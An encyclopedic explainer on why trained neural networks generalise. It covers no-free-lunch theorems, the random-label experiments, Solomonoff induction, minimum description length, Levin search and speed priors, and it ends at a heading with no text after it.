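# Inductive bias and program search: explanations of why trained neural networks generalise

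## Inductive bias and the puzzle of overfitting

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the same examples equally well. The term belongs to machine learning, in which programs acquire skills from examples rather than hand-written rules, but the underlying problem is much older. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The problem now arises in practice in deep learning, which trains large neural networks. These networks often have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so they could fit the examples in countless ways, most of which would fail on new cases. Training nevertheless tends to find a fit that works on new cases, and researchers disagree about why.

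### Learning a function from examples

In supervised learning, a learner receives inputs paired with their correct outputs and must return a function that gives an output for every possible input. A typical example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing (a frog, a truck, an airplane and so on). Researchers train on 50,000 photographs and hold back 10,000. The training error is the share of training images that the returned function labels wrongly. The test error is the share of held-back images it labels wrongly, which estimates how often it would go wrong on new images from the same source. Generalisation means accuracy on such new images, and the generalisation gap is the error on them minus the training error.

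A neural network computes a function by passing its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units multiplies the signal by a number, called its weight, and each unit then applies a nonlinear step, often replacing negative values with zero. The number of layers and the pattern of connections make up the architecture. Once the architecture is fixed, each setting of the weights gives one function. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can return.

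Training searches for a good setting by gradient descent. It starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are badly wrong. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and the training program takes a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

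Gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes much less computation than using the whole training set. Many training recipes add weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights towards zero. It is one of several regularisers, methods meant to stop a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training set.

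Training uses only the loss on the training examples, so the network's behaviour on all other inputs, including new images, is a by-product.

### Why data alone cannot settle a prediction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the difficulty with an example small enough that the possible functions can be counted. An unknown function f maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

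The observations leave 16 inputs open, with 19 possible outputs at each, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit perfectly. For each value from 0 to 18, exactly 19^15 of these functions have f(0) equal to that value, so the three observations leave every value of f(0) equally common. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions remain, and k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output at any unseen input.

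Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders after division by 19, passes through the same three points but gives 9. A statistician who initially considered every function equally likely would still assign probability 1/19 to each answer after seeing the three points. Holding back some data as a test does not help. If someone draws fitting functions at random until one also passes the test, the test data only add a few observations, and the function's remaining values are as random as before.

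Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the original versions in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Over three days, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule, sensible or not, makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so its average accuracy across the eight histories is one half.

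The No Free Lunch theorems apply even to cross-validation, a widely trusted way to choose among learning algorithms by picking the one that predicts best on held-back portions of the data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that predicts worst, does equally well on inputs outside the training set when averaged evenly over all possible target functions.

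The even average is itself a strong assumption. It makes every unseen output an independent random draw, so the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read it as an assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert treats it as a mathematical tool and does not defend it as a description of the world, but he adds that showing that the world is uneven does not by itself show which algorithm suits it. The theorems therefore give no reason to think all algorithms are equally good in practice, but they establish that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must have an inductive bias and will succeed only on problems that suit that bias.

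Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner can't get its bias from experience, by noticing which assumptions worked on earlier problems, because the same count applies one level up. If each past problem is a single observation that reveals a whole function, and the next problem is the unseen input, then every possible next function is compatible with the record in equally many ways.

A toy model of evolution shows that selection can strengthen an inductive bias but cannot produce one from a perfectly even population. In an infinite population, each creature computes a function from 19 possible values to the same 19 values, and all functions are equally common. Each day brings one input x, and a creature survives only if its output is x. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer correctly on those three inputs. On day four, when the input is new, only 1 in 19 of them survives,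 which is the rate expected by chance. More would survive if creatures with simple wiring had been more common in the first generation, but then the bias would have been there from the start.

### Restriction and preference

Mitchell (1997), in teaching material for his textbook *Machine Learning*, defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training examples, logically imply its predictions. He distinguishes a bias that restricts which hypotheses the learner can return from one that ranks them.

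His example of a restriction uses days described by six attributes: three kinds of sky, and two values each for temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. That makes 96 possible days and 2^96 ways of dividing them into days on which someone enjoys sport and days on which they do not. If the learner can return only conjunctions, such as "sunny and windy, anything else allowed", fewer than a thousand distinct functions remain, and a few examples can determine many predictions. However, the true function may not be a conjunction. For example, the person might enjoy sport on a sunny day and a cloudy day but not on a rainy day that is otherwise identical. No conjunction fits, because one that covers both sun and cloud must allow any sky, including rain.

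A preference bias favours some hypotheses over others without ruling any out. Mitchell's example is ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the attributes. Each of the 2^96 divisions can be represented by some tree. But ID3 grows its tree from the top, puts the most informative question first and stops once the tree fits the examples, so it tends to return a short tree even when many longer ones would also fit.

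Neural networks have both kinds of bias. The architecture limits which functions the network can represent, and the architecture and training procedure together determine which of the functions that fit the data the network learns. This effect is easy to produce but hard to predict. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2022) trained a two-layer and an eight-layer network on the same three data points, and the two generalised differently for reasons that were not obvious from their design.

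### The classical remedy: small classes

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment of generalisation before deep learning, relied mainly on restricting the set of functions a learner can choose from, called the hypothesis class. Its central idea is uniform convergence. A hypothesis class has this property if, given enough random examples, with high probability every function in the class has a training error within a small margin ε of its true error. If the learner finds a function with low training error, its true error is then probably low too, regardless of how the learner picked it.

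The case of a finite class shows why size matters. Take one function, chosen before the data arrive. Its training error on m random examples is an average, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, puts the probability that this average misses the true error by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2mε²). If the class contains |H| functions, the probability that at least one of them misses is at most |H| times as large. To keep that below some tolerated failure rate δ, it is enough to have

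m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

examples. A larger class gives luck more chances to produce a function that fits the sample and nothing else, and the sample must grow to compensate.

For infinite classes, theorists replace the count with a measure of capacity. The best known is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee grows stronger as the capacity falls. The theorem requires training and new examples to come independently from the same source, but it does not require the world to be simple.

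In the example of the 19-value function, suppose the learner may return any polynomial up to degree three, again in remainders after division by 19. This class has 19^4 = 130,321 members, and 19 of them pass through any three points, so a perfect fit at three points is no evidence that the learner has found the right function. The class of straight lines is much smaller, with 361 members. Three random outputs would fall on a line only one time in 19, so a line that fits is at least weak evidence. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another class with 361 members, all of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. It contains the cubic that gave f(0) = 9, and it too would fit three random outputs one time in 19. They chose this class after looking at the data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their choice, but someone who had happened to fix it in advance would have had exactly the same guarantee as someone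 who chose lines.

A small class protects against overfitting, which is fitting the training examples in a way that makes predictions on new examples worse. It does not protect against underfitting, where the class contains no good approximation to the truth and even the training error stays high. Choosing a class that is both small and suitable takes knowledge of the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this point to reconcile learning theory with the no-free-lunch theorems. They argue that the theory justifies a method relative to the class its user supplies, but that no theorem shows that the class suits the problem.

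In Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, the user orders classes of functions from small to large, and the method returns the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of its class. Regularisers such as weight decay looked like practical versions of this trade-off between fit and capacity. On this view, test error should fall as a model grows more flexible, then rise once the model starts to fit noise, so a perfect fit to the training data is a warning sign of overfitting.

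### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this picture under severe strain with a very simple experiment. They took standard image-recognition networks, replaced the label of every training image with a random one, and trained again with the settings unchanged. There was now nothing to learn. The networks fitted the labels anyway, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. With all regularisers off, the CIFAR-10 results were these:

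| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images. The networks also fitted images of pure noise.

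The formula for finite classes was already clearly useless here. If each of the small Inception's weights is a 32-bit number, its class has up to 2^(52.8 million) members. The formula then requires about 1.8 billion examples to guarantee that training and true error agree to within ten percentage points, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. But a defender of the classical account could reply that perhaps gradient descent can reach only a small part of the class, and the theory applies to that part.

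The random-label results rule out this reply. No function can do better than chance on fresh random labels, so any function's true error on them is about 90%. If the reachable part of the class were small enough for uniform convergence, the training error would also have to be near 90%, but it was zero, so the reachable part must be large. Yet the same networks, trained in the same way, generalise well when the labels are real.

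Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisers help networks generalise but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason they do, and their results support this. Removing weight decay from the small Inception, with no other regulariser present, lowered its test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%. Random cropping, which supplies slightly altered copies of the training images, helped more and raised accuracy to 89.31%. On ImageNet, removing all regularisers lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The evidence is mostly consistent, though the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

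The classical theorems still hold after the experiment, but they fail to explain why trained networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a small class is the condition for a guarantee, and that a learner without a guarantee may still do well on the problems it actually encounters. Later work found more results that the classical explanation does not cover, such as double descent, in which test error can fall again as models grow past the point of perfect fit.

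All three networks in the table fitted every true label and could fit all or nearly all random ones, yet their test accuracies on real images range from 52% to 86%. Neither training error nor the ability to memorise can explain that spread. For each network, there are surely weight settings that label the training images correctly and new images at random. Training did not find them, and with some architectures it found fits that generalised much better than with others. The inductive bias is mostly a preference among fits that nobody explicitly specified.

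### What divides the explanations

There are several accounts of this preference. One holds that a very flexible learner can generalise as long as it has a soft preference for simple fits. Another holds that simple functions may occupy so much of the space of weights that almost any search would find one. Others attribute more of the preference to the path that gradient descent takes, or describe training as a tractable search over programs, with the network's weights as the code. Some of these views are compatible with each other.

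The explanations differ on whether researchers should expect to find compact algorithms or many narrow rules of thumb inside a trained network. They also differ on what training can find, because gradient descent may be unable to reach a function in a feasible number of steps even if that function fits well and has a short description. Both differences reflect a doubt about whether the word "simple" explains why networks succeed or only renames their success. Whatever kind of function training turns out to favour, the examples may fit one of that kind that the designers never intended. The same bias that explains success would then also explain a failure that the training error does not reveal.

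## Predicting with all possible programs: Solomonoff induction

The most exact theory of a preference for simple explanations, developed by Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), is older than deep learning. Solomonoff, who had trained as a physicist, attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011) in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine print a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues does not have that form. McCarthy then wondered whether a machine that printed the known part of the sequence and kept going would give a reasonable prediction. The discussion ended there, leaving open which machine to trust when many print the same beginning but continue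 differently.

Solomonoff eventually chose to use all of them and give more weight to those with shorter programs. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) presented several versions of this idea with few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework in his 1971 dissertation, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010).

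In Solomonoff's theory, the learner predicts the next symbol in a single sequence. Solomonoff held that almost every problem of induction fits this form. In supervised learning, for example, one can write out each photograph followed by its label, then add a new photograph and predict the label that follows. However, Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that joining examples into one sequence can add information that they did not contain, for instance if someone has sorted them. His version learns from a set of separate sequences, but he proves that the resulting priors belong to the same class as Solomonoff's.

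### Machines, programs and Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with a finite list of rules and unlimited memory. The modern form of Solomonoff induction uses a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input, the program, one bit at a time without going back and writes its output one bit at a time without erasing. A machine U is universal if it can imitate every other machine. This means that for each machine T there is a finite string r, in effect an interpreter for T, such that for every program p, U prints the same output on r followed by p as T prints on p alone.

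The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print the string and stop. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a program needs only the instruction to repeat and the number of repetitions, which takes about 20 bits. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits can have a program that short.

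K is usually defined for prefix-free programs, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine can then detect where a program ends without a special end marker. The condition also allows program lengths to be converted into probabilities. If a fair coin supplies the input, the chance that it starts with a particular program of length n is 2^(−n). No run of tosses can start with two different programs from a prefix-free set, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1. Without the condition, the 2^n strings of each length would have a combined weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Solomonoff encountered this problem in a 1960 report and worked around it by adding a factor that penalised length.

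### Building the predictor

Imagine feeding a universal machine an endless series of fair coin tosses. The universal prior gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all inputs p that make the machine print x and would not yet do so if cut shorter

To predict the next bit, the learner keeps the inputs whose output begins with the data x and compares the total weight of those that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1 next. The probability that the next bit is b, given x, is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b.

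A toy machine illustrates the arithmetic. It isn't universal, and it runs only the five instructions in the table and prints nothing on any other input. The data are 010101, and all weights are in units of 1/1,024.

| Program | What the machine prints | Weight at the start | Weight left after 010101 | Continues with 0 | Continues with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 forever | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
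| 01 | 1 forever | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 01 over and over | 128 | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| 101 | a copy of the rest of its input | 128 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1100000 | 010101, then 1 forever | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 776 | 138 | 129 | 9 |

The copying program keeps only 2 of its 128 units because it needs six further coin tosses to come out as 010101, which happens one time in 64. The program that switches to 1s after six bits fits the data as well as steady alternation does, but it is four bits longer and so starts with one sixteenth as much weight. The predictor therefore gives a probability of 129/138, or 93.5%, that the next bit is 0.

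After seeing only the first 0, the same predictor would have given another 0 a 63% probability, because the short program that prints only 0s had not yet been ruled out. The next bit ruled it out. The predictor never needs to adjust the weights, because it learns only by discarding programs that the data contradict.

The starting weights add up to 776, not 1,024, because the machine prints nothing for some coin tosses. On a universal machine, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can likewise sum to less than one at any point in the sequence, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Theorists call such an incomplete probability a semimeasure. Solomonoff preferred to rescale it so that the probabilities sum to one, and had a long technical argument with Levin about whether to do so.

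### The mixture bound

The same predictor can also be described as a weighted mixture of experts. The first tosses spell out the interpreter for some machine T, and the later tosses become T's random input. Each machine acts as an expert that assigns its own probabilities to sequences, and its prior weight w is 2^(−length of its interpreter). In the toy example, the copying program is an expert that treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two descriptions define exactly the same class of priors.

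Log loss measures how well a predictor does. The loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to that bit, so it is zero if the probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and large if it was close to 0. The probability the predictor gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn, so the total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x.

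The mixture M is a sum that contains the term w·ν(x), where ν(x) is the probability that one chosen expert gives to x. None of the other terms is negative, so

M(x) ≥ w·ν(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

loss of M on x ≤ loss of the expert on x + log₂(1/w)

The predictor's excess loss over any expert, called its regret, is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the expert's weight, however long the sequence. In the toy example, the expert that prints 01 over and over has a weight of 1/8 and loses nothing on 010101, so the predictor can lose at most three bits. It has lost log₂(1,024/138), or 2.89 bits, nearly all of it on the first two symbols. If the alternation continues forever, the total approaches three bits.

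On a universal machine, the experts include every computable predictor, because a machine can turn coin tosses into output with the probabilities that the predictor gives. The length of a predictor's program determines its weight, so the penalty in bits is that length. For a predictor with a 1,000-bit program, the penalty over a million symbols is at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

To have a finite penalty, a machine must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine using a header of fixed length. Being able to print every sequence is not enough. Young compares a machine that copies its input with one that prints only 0s. The copying machine can print any sequence, but it gives n zeros a probability of 2^(−n), while the other machine gives them a probability of 1. The copying machine's regret therefore grows by one bit with every symbol.

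### What the guarantee covers

The bound holds for every individual sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires the rival predictors to be computable, but not nature itself. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards this as easier to defend than assuming that nature is computable, since any prediction method that people can actually develop is plausibly an algorithm.

In 1978 Solomonoff published a theorem showing that if the data come from a source with a computable probability distribution P, the expected squared errors of his predictor, added up over all future time, have a finite sum of roughly K(P). Its predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence in which every second bit is a binary digit of π and the rest are coin tosses. The predictor will become nearly certain of the digits of π, while its predictions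 for the tosses will approach a probability of one half.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Every predictor's average loss over all n-bit sequences, weighted equally, is at least n bits, the same as the loss from guessing 50% for every bit. The weights that Solomonoff's predictor gives to programs are its inductive bias. With them, it does much better than 50% guessing on sequences that some program predicts well, and slightly worse on the rest.

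The finite penalty can also be so large that the bound is useless. A predictor with a one-megabyte program has a penalty of up to eight million bits, but pure guessing loses only one million bits on a sequence of one million bits. Specialised methods often have long programs because they contain a lot of background knowledge, so Ebtekar and colleagues give the machine access to such knowledge from the start.

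The derivation gives a bound of the same form for any positive weights that add up to no more than one, whether or not they favour short programs. For this reason, Sterkenburg doubts that the theorem justifies Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. A weaker conclusion does follow. Because there are infinitely many programs and the total weight is limited, no prior can give them all the same positive weight, and the penalty is small only for those with large weights.

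### Changing the machine

K and M both depend on the choice of universal machine. Suppose that U and V are two such machines, and that an interpreter for U's programs takes c bits on V. Put this interpreter in front of the shortest U-program for x, and V will print x too. Therefore

K on V ≤ K on U + c

The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for V's programs on U. For any string, the two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. This result is called the invariance theorem. Solomonoff proved a version of it before Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same idea, but he needed complexity only as a step towards prediction, and it is now named after Kolmogorov. For the prior, the theorem means that M on V is at least 2^(−c) times M on U.

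A constant of 10,000 bits is negligible for a string of a billion bits but overwhelming for one of a hundred bits. For two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero as a sequence grows. But if someone chooses the string before the machines, they can make the difference in its complexity as large as they like, because a machine can have that string built in. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that predictions agree, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Critics count the free choice of machine among the theory's main weaknesses.

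### Why no computer can run it

K is not computable. Suppose some program could calculate it. A second program could then go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a K above one million, and print it. Apart from the calculator, the second program needs only a few lines. If its total length is, say, 50,000 bits, it prints a string that supposedly has no program shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If the calculator is longer than that, a larger threshold gives the same result, since writing a larger number takes few extra bits.)

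The prior M(x) is slightly easier to handle. A computer can run ever more programs for ever longer, adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output begins with x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but no one can tell how far below M(x) it still is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may yet print x. A prediction is harder to approximate because it divides one rising estimate by another. The result converges in the limit, but it may go up and down on the way, so more computing may make it less accurate. Leike and Hutter (2015) analysed how far these quantities are from being computable in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

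A cleverer design could not avoid the problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence in which each new bit is one that the predictor, given the bits so far, assigns a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, since this procedure generates it, and a program that follows the procedure predicts every bit perfectly. The predictor's regret against that program therefore grows forever.

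Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2). In the sequence built against this predictor, each bit is the one the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 0. The estimate starts at one half, so the first bit is 0. The estimate then falls to one third, so the second bit is 1, which returns the estimate to one half. The pattern repeats, giving 010101…, which the toy machine learned with a total loss of less than three bits.

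Adding the hostile program to the mixture does not solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is also computable and has a hostile sequence of its own. So no computable predictor can compete with all computable predictors. Levin's framework avoids this argument by admitting every program, including those that stop producing predictions. A computer can list all programs, but it cannot list exactly those that always produce a next prediction. As described above, the resulting predictor is not computable.

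Solomonoff accepted this and called his theory a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. But an approximation that stops after a fixed amount of computing is a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction defeats it. Neth (2022) adds in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two such approximations may never come to agree, even where the ideal predictors would. A trained neural network is also computable, so it can't have the universal guarantee of Solomonoff's predictor, though it may share the preference for short programs.

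### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, or MDL, keeps the idea of measuring explanations in bits and gives up universality. Jorma Rissanen, who introduced it, credited Solomonoff's work as its basis. In its simplest form, a statistician fixes a language for describing hypotheses, one in which lengths are easy to calculate, and chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

(bits to describe H) + (bits to describe the data with the help of H)

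The first term penalises complexity and the second penalises poor fit. If a hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term under an efficient code is about −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the data, which is the log loss again.

For the previous section's function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, specifying one value takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits. Listing the three observed outputs takes 12.7 bits. A straight line through the points has two coefficients and takes 8.5 bits, while a cubic has four and takes 17, more than listing the outputs. MDL therefore favours the line (ignoring the bit or two needed to specify which kind of description follows). But if the language had a short name for the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, the cubic that predicted 9 would also take only 8.5 bits. The inductive bias therefore lies in the choice of language, which must be fixed before the data are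 seen.

MDL also handles noise. Suppose the statistician has seen all 19 outputs, and all but one equal their inputs. A polynomial through every point generally needs 19 coefficients, or about 81 bits. The line plus a note of which output differs and its value takes 17 bits. Under MDL, an imperfect fit is therefore better when recording the exception takes fewer bits than fitting it.

Solomonoff's predictor adds up all the programs that fit, while MDL in this form chooses one. The difference is smaller than it looks. Gács and Vitányi give an inequality that puts −log₂ M(x) within about 2·log₂(k) bits of k, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the two figures differ by at most about 20 bits. Restricting the language lets us calculate and compare the lengths of candidate descriptions, but someone still has to find the short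 one among enormously many alternatives.

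## Searching program space in finite time: Levin search and its successors

Solomonoff's predictor cannot run on a computer, partly because there is no general way to tell which programs will never finish. In 1973, Levin published a way to search through all programs without knowing which ones finish. It works on problems where a proposed answer can be checked quickly, the kind McCarthy had described at Dartmouth. In factoring, for example, finding two numbers whose product is a given large number may take very long, but multiplying them to check takes almost no time. In learning from examples, the check is whether a program gives the right output for every training input.

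### Dividing time among programs

Levin search gives every program a share of the computer's time, and the share halves with each extra bit of length. A simple version works in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, the searcher runs each program of at most i bits from the beginning for up to 2^(i − length) steps, including the steps needed to check any output. The search ends when an output passes the check; otherwise the next phase begins and every program's step limit doubles. A program that loops forever is cut off at its limit, so it can't stall the search.

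A 3-bit program that needs five steps to produce and check a correct answer gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and four in phase 5. It succeeds in phase 6, when it gets eight.

The total cost is easy to work out. If the programs are prefix-free, their shares add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. A program of length l that needs t steps succeeds in the first phase with 2^(i−l) ≥ t, which means i ≥ l + log₂ t. Rounding i up to a whole number at most doubles the cost, so 2^i is less than 2 × 2^l × t. All the earlier phases together take less than another 2^i steps. Therefore

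total time < 4 × 2^l × t

In the small example, the six phases take at most 126 steps, and the bound is 160. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives a bound of 2^l × t for a version that runs all programs in parallel and never restarts them. The table applies that bound to a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

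| Length of the program | Steps to find it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10^33 | 4 × 10^16 years |

A hundred bits is about thirteen characters of ordinary text.

### Optimal up to a constant

The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Suppose the fastest possible factoring program is 10,000 bits long and nobody has discovered it. Levin search would still take at most 2^10,000 times as long as that program takes to factor a number and have its answer checked. As the numbers grow, the two running times grow at the same rate. Complexity theorists usually ignore constant factors, and by that standard Levin search is an optimal factoring program that anyone can write down today.

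Ignoring constant factors hides almost everything that matters here. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber quotes Levin's comment: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Hutter illustrates the problem with a cruder search than Levin's, which runs the first program on a list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. The hundredth program gets only one step in 2^100. But Levin search is itself a program somewhere on the list, so the crude method counts as only a constant factor slower than Levin search, however large that factor is.

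A cleverer schedule can't remove the constant for all programs at once. The shares of time must add up to 1, so a searcher that tries some programs sooner has to try others later. Schmidhuber makes this precise for a searcher that starts from any probability distribution P over programs. He calls it bias-optimal if it finds any solution p that needs t steps within a total time of t/P(p). Levin search comes within a small factor of this for any P, and 2^(−length) is only the default for someone who knows nothing else about the problem. Reducing the search time for a particular program therefore requires giving it a higher probability before the search starts.

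### Kt complexity and the speed prior

Levin search finds programs roughly in order of their length plus the logarithm of their running time. Levin's Kt complexity applies the same sum to strings:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of the time p takes to print x), over all programs p

A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a score of about 30 bits, which is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Doubling the running time adds as much to the score as one extra bit of length, so a program that is ten bits longer has a lower score only if it is more than 1,024 times faster. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a search can run all programs up to a given score, raising the limit until one prints x.

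The same discount for slow programs can be built into prediction. Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind in 2002 and named it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own, which divides each program's weight in Solomonoff's prior by its running time:

S(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) / (time p takes to print x), over all programs p that print x

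Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version is the same sum with 2^(−2 × length) instead of 2^(−length), so it penalises length twice as heavily.

The previous section's mixture argument carries over almost unchanged. Suppose that an l-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in t(n) steps. Its own term makes S at least 2^(−l)/t(n), and taking −log₂ gives

loss of S ≤ l + log₂ t(n)

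For Solomonoff's predictor the penalty was l alone. The extra term grows very slowly if the program is reasonably fast. With l = 1,000 and t(n) = n², the loss over a million symbols is at most 1,040 bits. Each time the predictor makes an error, meaning that the symbol it rates most probable is wrong, it has given the right symbol a probability of at most one half and so loses at least one bit. It therefore makes at most 1,040 errors in a million predictions. Filan and colleagues prove that, for both priors, the number of errors grows only logarithmically on any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of n).

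The two priors handle noisy data differently. Suppose the data come from a random source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Over n symbols, the variant's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities by an amount that grows no faster than √(n log n), so the excess per symbol shrinks to zero. Filan and colleagues could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect that it is false. A program that prints coin tosses has to contain about one bit for each toss, and his prior penalises every bit twice.

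Both priors are computable, but for strings of length n, the known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n), for the variant. No method can approximate either closely in polynomial time. The proof reuses Putnam's construction from the previous section. If a fast approximation existed, a fast program could use it to print a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong, contradicting the bound, which allows only logarithmically many errors. A predictor that succeeds on every sequence computable in polynomial time must itself take more than polynomial time. On sequences that are easy to compute, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time, while the known method for the variant still takes exponential time.

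### Moving the constant elsewhere

Hutter found a way to stop 2^l from multiplying the running time. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of a function, for example a slow program that computes it, and divides the computer among three jobs:

1. One tenth of the time goes to listing all proofs in a formal logical system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program computes the specified function within a stated time bound, the algorithm puts that program on a list.
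2. Another tenth goes to calculating those time bounds for the input at hand.
3. The remaining eight tenths go to running the program that currently has the best bound, with a restart and a doubled budget whenever the budget runs out.

For any program p with a provable time bound, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time bound) + d × (time to calculate that bound) + c

where c and d depend on p but not on the input. In multiplying two n × n matrices, the textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. If a provably correct method with about n² log n steps exists, Hutter's algorithm will come within a factor of about five of it on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever discovers that method. Levin search is no use for this problem, because checking a product takes about as long as computing it.

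However, c is more than 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. Even a 1,000-bit proof, extremely short for a formal proof, makes c larger than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and compares them to the matrix method with n^2.81 steps, which he says nobody uses because its constant is too large for matrices of practical size. The algorithm also needs a complete specification of the function, and he says it does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Learning from examples is such a problem, because many functions fit the examples and no proof can establish which one is intended.

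### A search for simple neural networks

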